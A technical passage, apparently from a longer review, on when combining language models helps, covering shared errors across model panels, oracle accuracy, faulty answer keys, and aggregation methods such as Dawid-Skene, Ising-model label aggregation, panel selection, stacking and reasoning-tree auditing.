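Comparing models two at a time does not measure β, the share of questions that every model in the panel gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses β to express oracle accuracy, 1 − β, which is the upper limit for any rule that selects one of the models' answers. Such a rule can therefore improve on the best model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus β.

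In June 2026, Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small open models. On 330 problems from MATH-500, the best model solved 83.6%. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A rule that picked a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 94.8%, which is 11.2 percentage points more than the best model.

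Pairwise correlations don't determine β, even when known exactly. Chen proves this with two panels of three models. In both, each model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as if the errors were independent. The last column of the table adds the accuracy of a majority vote on two-option questions.

| Panel | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
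|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| First panel | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Second panel | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

β ranges from 0% to 25% even though all the pairwise correlations are zero. The panel in which at least one model is always right has by far the least accurate majority vote, because its errors nearly always occur two at a time. β therefore sets an upper limit on a vote's accuracy but predicts its actual accuracy poorly.

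Predicting β from correlations requires assuming a pattern for the errors. Chen used the Gaussian hidden-score model that Turkmen and colleagues applied to language models. The average correlation between hidden scores was 0.78, which predicts that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of the problems. The real rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. Chen also warns that it is easy to use the right-or-wrong correlation of 0.53 by mistake, which lowers the prediction to 0.16% and makes the real rate look 32 times as high as predicted.

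The gap grew with the size of the panel. For random pairs of models the prediction was right, as it has to be, and for the full panel it was too low by the factor of 2.5. Chen explains this with a small set of questions that defeat every model. If a share π of questions is like that, and each of m models fails independently at rate a on the rest, then

β = π + (1 − π) · aᵐ

The second term soon vanishes as models are added, leaving only π. In the Gaussian model, β instead falls towards zero as the panel grows, because eventually at least one model answers correctly by chance.

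The Gaussian model already predicts about seven of the seventeen problems. Ten faulty reference answers, or correct answers in a form that the grading program didn't recognise, would be enough to explain the rest. Chen's test on competitive programming is less vulnerable to such errors because it kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on the same 5 of the 63 problems, or 7.9%, about three times the predicted rate. The interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.5 to 6.2.

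### How the answer format changes the count

Whether all the models fail on the same question depends heavily on the question's format. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen removed the options from the same questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which five language models graded by majority vote. All 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%).

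Chen takes this as evidence that the format matters, since the questions stayed the same. Much of the difference probably comes from guessing, as with the oracle accuracy on the Colombian law questions. If 18 models chose at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. The free-response figure also depends on the graders. It falls to 3.8% if one grader's approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if all must approve.

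The questions without complete results were harder on average, so the true rate may be higher than 12.7%. Most labelling tasks resemble the multiple-choice version. With three sentiment labels, at least one model in a large enough panel will nearly always choose the right label, but the majority may still choose a wrong one.

### Other reasons for the same wrong answer

All of these studies examine existing models without altering them, so they can measure how often the models' errors overlap but provide little evidence of the cause. At least three causes would produce the patterns on the leaderboards.

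**Faulty answer keys.** When the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked as making the same mistake. This affects strong models most because they make few real mistakes. Suppose 5% of the recorded answers on a four-option test are wrong, strong models give the true answer to 90% of questions and weak models to 60%, and all errors are otherwise independent and evenly spread. The next table compares the result with the HELM estimates.

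| Pair | HELM estimate | 5% faulty key, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and strong | 74% | 78% |
| Strong and weak | 58% | 50% |
| Weak and weak | 52% | 37% |

A faulty answer key alone can thus make accurate models appear to share more errors. But it explains too little of the agreement between weak models, and Gorbett and colleagues have evidence that much of the overlap in their data is real. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, regardless of the answer key. On three data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and these contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The proof requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which is less certain for a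 mixed film review than for arithmetic.

The opposite bias appears when a language model supplies the answer key. When *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* treated one model's answers as correct, the measured accuracy of weaker models rose, because the mistakes they shared with that model were counted as correct. Studies that grade models with other models can therefore miss some of the errors they are meant to find.

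Question writers try to make wrong options plausible. Suppose that every four-option question has one tempting wrong answer, which strong models pick in 85% of their errors and weak models in 69%, and that models choose independently when they are wrong. When both models are wrong, two strong models would agree 74% of the time and two weak ones 52%, as on HELM. A strong and a weak model would agree 61% of the time, slightly more than the estimated 58%. In this case, weak models would favor the same wrong options as strong ones, but less consistently.

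The Hugging Face figures fit this account less well. The same reasoning predicts 42% agreement for a strong-weak pair, but the estimate is 38%, which is lower than for two weak models. Strong and weak models there seem to choose somewhat different wrong answers. This is the best evidence in these data that they make different kinds of mistakes, although the gap is small and comes from a regression rather than a direct count.

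**Common training text.** Models trained on the same false statement may repeat it, and models trained on another model's output may repeat its mistakes. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more often, which fits this explanation, but they usually share training methods too. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers can't compare pairs of models that share training text with pairs that don't. Models from different companies may also be related, as the almost identical errors of the Google and Writer models suggest.

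## Attempts to gain more from a vote

Most of the votes described so far counted every model equally and used whichever models were available. Researchers have tried to do better by weighting the votes, by choosing or training the models differently, and by having another model combine the answers. Many of these methods need labelled data, meaning items whose correct answers are known. Researchers who have such data can also use it to find the best single model, so a method that needs labels should beat both that model and the plain vote.

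### Weighted votes

Kohli tried three other voting rules on his nine judges. The first weights each judge by its accuracy on four fifths of the items, then applies those weights to the rest. The second also gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of others. These two rules need labelled data.

The third rule, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs none. It estimates each voter's error pattern from agreement alone:

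1. Take the majority label of each item as its provisional answer.
2. Count how often each voter gives each label for each provisional answer.
3. Use these counts to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, treating the voters as independent given the label.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

If the voters are independent given the label, only the correct answer makes them agree more than chance would, so a voter that often agrees with the others must be accurate. When voters share errors, frequent agreement no longer implies accuracy. Suppose five models answer two-option questions. Two are copies of each other with an accuracy of 70%, and the other three err independently, each with an accuracy of 80%. A majority vote is right 84.8% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method gives increasing weight to the copies because they always agree. It ends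 up rating them 100% accurate and the three better models 62% accurate, so it outputs the copies' answer and is right only 70% of the time.

The table gives the accuracy of each rule on Kohli's four data sets, in percent.

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Accuracy weights | Correlation-based weights | Best judge alone | Independent-vote benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
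| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Weighting votes by accuracy made almost no difference because the judges were similarly accurate. On MNLI their accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were close enough that any five judges outweighed the other four and any four outweighed any three. The weights could therefore change the result only on the 11 tied items, and they added two correct answers in a thousand.

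Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent-vote benchmark. The correlation-based weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers them unstable.

Kohli's table suggests that a weighted vote can get much more out of a panel worth about two independent votes, although he concludes that no weighting scheme can. Giving all the weight to the best judge is a weighted vote, and it closed between a third and almost half of the gap on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. Some of that is luck, because he identified the best judge on the same items, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI. The effective number of votes describes a panel with equal weights, so it doesn't limit what other rules can gain.

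### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption of independence. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. For yes-or-no questions, let J be 1 if a judge votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". For each correct label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

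exp( Σ hⱼ·Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ·Jⱼ·Jₖ )

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. A larger hⱼ makes judge j more likely to vote "yes". A positive coupling Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k vote "yes" together more often than their separate tendencies would predict. The method estimates these numbers by alternating between provisional answers and error patterns, much as Dawid and Skene do, so it needs no labelled data. It needs many unlabelled items, however, because ten judges have 45 couplings for each label.

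This approach can succeed where ordinary weighting fails if the judges' agreement depends on the correct label. Suppose a very large panel looks for toxic comments, and half the comments are toxic. 30% of the judges vote "toxic" on harmless comments, and 90% do on three quarters of the toxic comments. The remaining toxic comments contain coded insults that only 10% of the judges recognise. Each judge is right 70% of the time on both harmless and toxic comments, so weighting by accuracy gives every judge the same weight, and the majority mislabels every coded insult, an eighth of all comments. But harmless comments always draw about 30% "toxic" votes, so a rule that labels a comment toxic when the share is about 10% or 90% makes no errors. The error floor derived by Turkmen and colleagues does not apply here, because their model assumes the same error pattern for both labels.

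Accounting for the dependence between judges may improve accuracy only slightly in a panel of three. In one worked example, two judges nearly always agree and the third usually differs from them. For one set of votes, ordinary weighting gives "yes" a probability of 97% when the true probability is 4%. Such votes are rare, however. Over all eight possible sets of votes, the model that correctly accounts for the dependence is right 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for ordinary weighting.

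Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on the votes of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
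| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

The better Ising model beat the ordinary weighted vote by seven to ten points, far more than any rule gained over the majority vote in Kohli's tests. If the couplings are the same for both labels, they cancel out when the two labels are compared, and the best rule is again a weighted vote with a threshold. The results in the third row therefore come from a weighted vote with better weights, which is further evidence against Kohli's view that weights can't help much.

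The comparison leaves out the best single judge, though, which beat every rule on three of Kohli's four data sets. The majority vote scored only 56% on summaries, which is barely better than guessing because about half the summaries were accurate. The judges must therefore have leaned heavily towards one answer. The ordinary weighted vote corrects part of this lean by moving its threshold, and the Ising model may score higher partly because it finds a better threshold.

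On the summary task, the model with separate couplings did slightly worse than the simpler model, even though the judges were much more strongly coupled on accurate summaries than on inaccurate ones. Separate couplings are meant to use this kind of difference.

### Choosing the voters

Turkmen and colleagues study how to choose a voting panel from a fixed pool of models. They prove that if models err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. This no longer holds when errors are correlated, because a very accurate model adds little if it gives the same answers as models already on the panel.

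Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It builds the panel as follows:

1. Collect every candidate's answers to a set of labelled true-or-false items.
2. Choose the model whose answers are most informative about the correct label.
3. For each remaining model, calculate how much its answers would add to what the chosen models' answers already reveal, and include the model that adds most.
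4. Repeat the third step until the panel is full.
5. For each possible combination of answers, look up which label was more often correct in the labelled items, and output that label.

The last step replaces the majority vote. If errors are equally likely for both labels, the information that a new model adds is

(information about the label) − (overlap with the panel's answers) + (overlap with the panel's errors)

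There are two reasons for the third term. Accurate models agree largely because they are right, so subtracting all overlap between their answers would penalise accuracy. A rule can also make use of shared errors if it has learned their pattern.

On medical exam questions, the four most accurate candidates all came from OpenAI. The method instead selected GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with accuracies from 83.1% down to 72.9%. This panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, the method's panel of four had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 15.0% for the four most accurate models.

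These gains are small. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9% on the medical questions, so the five most accurate models together did no better than the best of them. A version of the method without the third term did even worse, at around 17.3%, because it selected weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano only because they differed from the others.

Larger panels were worse too. With all 13 candidates on MMLU, the error rate rose to about 17.1%. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 combinations, and the researchers had only 8,000 labelled items to estimate which label goes with each combination.

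### A weaker voter that makes different mistakes

Suppose a panel has two language models that each label 90 of 100 headlines correctly. The third voter could be another strong language model or a weaker encoder that labels 84 correctly. With two possible labels, the third vote matters only on headlines where the first two models disagree. The table compares the third language model with two possible encoders, each of which labels 84 headlines correctly.

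| First two models | Headlines | Third language model right | First encoder right | Second encoder right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86 | 84 | 74 | 76 |
| Disagree | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total right** | 100 | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| **Majority right** | – | 91 | 93 | 90 |

The first encoder makes the panel more accurate than the third language model does, even though it is six points less accurate on its own. The second encoder makes the panel less accurate. Its errors correlate at only about 0.22 with those of the first two models, compared with 0.61 for the third language model, but it is right on only half of the headlines where the first two models disagree and its vote decides the result. These headlines are likely to be hard, and a weaker encoder will often do badly on them. Its overall accuracy and error correlation don't show whether it will, so the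 useful test is to score it on labelled items where the other voters disagree.

Chen found that adding weaker models usually lowers accuracy. He formed all 455 panels of three from 15 models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to much cheaper ones. On average, a panel's vote scored ten percentage points below the panel's best member on MMLU-Pro and two points below on a set of easier questions. Panels whose errors were less correlated did somewhat better on MMLU-Pro, but the trend was not statistically significant.

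He then removed most of the difference in quality. He compared panels of three different models, drawn from six with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, with three answers from the best model alone. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. The mixed panels were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and their lead was between 1 and 5 points in all 60 random divisions of the data. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2 points and not statistically significant. Different models therefore seem to be worth combining when they are about equally good, though establishing that they are also requires labelled data.

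### Varying the prompts or the training

Prompts are the easiest thing to vary, and doing so requires no labelled data. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, varied them in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. His system ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem and took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. He replaced some of the standard prompts with instructions to try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or identify the type of problem before solving it.

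| Model and prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard prompt only (average of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, five standard, one of each other kind | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b, three standard, five others | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two of each kind | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20b, standard prompt only (average of 3 runs) | 31.0 |

Varied prompts brought no large gain, and switching to the smaller model lowered the score by eight problems. The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety means worse performance, because each mixture had only one run and scores with the standard prompt already had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems.

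His explanation is that random sampling already makes the attempts independent, so varied prompts have nothing left to improve. He cites a negative error correlation on every problem for which he could calculate one. But his formula gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the data. It compares the attempts with the success rate on the same problem, which removes the differences between problems that cause most of the correlation. This mistake doesn't affect the scores, but it leaves his explanation untested. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between one model's repeated answers, which suggests that random sampling left plenty of dependence for varied prompts to remove.

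A higher score was also possible. The competition's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, six more than voting solved on average. Nitarach attributes the difference to correct answers that lost the vote, although some of it must come from comparing 20 attempts with eight.

Researchers with labelled data can vary the training instead. *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to identify psychological defence mechanisms in emotional-support conversations. The labels were eight kinds of defence and "no defence", and entries were scored by macro-F1 over the eight kinds. The researchers divided the training data into five parts and fine-tuned five copies of Ministral-8B, a small language model, leaving out a different part each time. A vote among the five scored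 0.373, compared with 0.315 for the organisers' single model.

Much of that difference depended on 738 extra training conversations, which GPT-5.2 wrote to add examples of the rarer labels. The five voters were trained on them, but the organisers' model was not. The table separates the two effects.

| Voters | With synthetic conversations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.307 | 0.315 |
| Five copies of Ministral | 0.373 | 0.319 |
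| Six, using two training methods | 0.391 | 0.369 |
| Nine, using two training methods and two base models | 0.420 | 0.378 |

Voting among the five copies gained 6.6 points with the synthetic conversations and almost nothing without them. Adding the second training method, by contrast, helped more without them. The test had only 472 items, and some labels were rare, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

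For the second training method, Steigerwald and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to Ministral's internal activity instead of training the model to write the label. When they replaced the classifier with three voters trained to write the label, the score stayed at 0.373. They take this as evidence that different methods make different errors. The classifier was also slightly more accurate on its own in their earlier tests, so its accuracy may explain part of the gain.

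The last three voters used Microsoft's Phi-4 as their base model. Their votes could change the answer only on the 142 items where the other six were divided enough, and did so on 39. The score was nearly the same when Llama (0.417) or a counselling model (0.414) replaced Phi-4.

### Replacing the vote with another model

Stacking trains a second model to predict the correct label from the voters' answers. The second model can learn that a voter is reliable when it chooses one label and unreliable when it chooses another, which a single weight per voter can't capture. The lookup rule of Turkmen and colleagues is a simple form of stacking.

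Karaca and Eravcı tried two kinds of stacking on their Turkish citations. Logistic regression scored 91.0% and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored 91.3%, compared with 90.2% for the majority vote. If these scores come from the validation set, XGBoost classified about six more citations correctly than the majority vote. Both kinds of stacking needed labelled citations for training.

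These methods use only the final answers, but a model can also read the reasoning behind them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each model's reasoning into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. Where the tree branches, another language model, the auditor, reads the steps before the split and the next few on each branch. It chooses the better-supported branch and repeats this until one answer is left.

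They tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems and on MMLU, with voters of 3 to 8 billion parameters organised in four ways. It beat majority voting by 3.2 points on average. Simply asking a language model to judge the candidates' reasoning was half a point worse than voting, so comparing the reasoning where it diverges seems to matter. When a minority was right and the majority wrong, the method recovered the correct answer in 82% of cases on AMC, a set of competition problems, and 65% on GSM8K.

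An untrained auditor needs no labelled data, but Yang and colleagues also trained theirs on problems with known answers so that it would follow the majority less often. If more than one answer remains, the auditor may solve the problem itself and choose the answer that matches its own. Some of the gain may therefore come from having an extra solver.

A summarising model reads the voters' answers and writes a new one, so it can be right when every voter is wrong. The panel's oracle accuracy therefore does not limit it. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to give such a model. Eight language models with five prompts each provided 40 candidates, and the researchers used 400 labelled questions to choose five of them. Their main method adds one candidate at a time, first picking the language model that most improves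 the summariser's accuracy and then the best prompt for that model.

The table compares this method with choosing the most accurate candidates or favouring those that disagree with one another. Accuracies are in percent.

| How the five candidates were chosen | Competition mathematics | Causal reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 37.7 | 77.7 | 74.6 |
| Most different, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
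| Greatest improvement to the summariser | 65.4 | 81.2 | 73.8 |

Choosing candidates for accuracy failed badly on the mathematics problems, as did choosing them for difference on MMLU-Pro. Testing candidates together with the summariser was more reliable but took about 16,000 calls to the summariser. On the mathematics problems, giving the summariser all 40 answers worked just as well (65.8%) and required no selection. But in all these tests the summariser also received each candidate's accuracy, which takes labelled data to measure.

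A summariser, unlike a vote count, can also be affected by the order of the answers. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave a summariser the same five answers in different orders. Placing the most accurate models' answers last instead of first raised its accuracy by one to three points in most cases.
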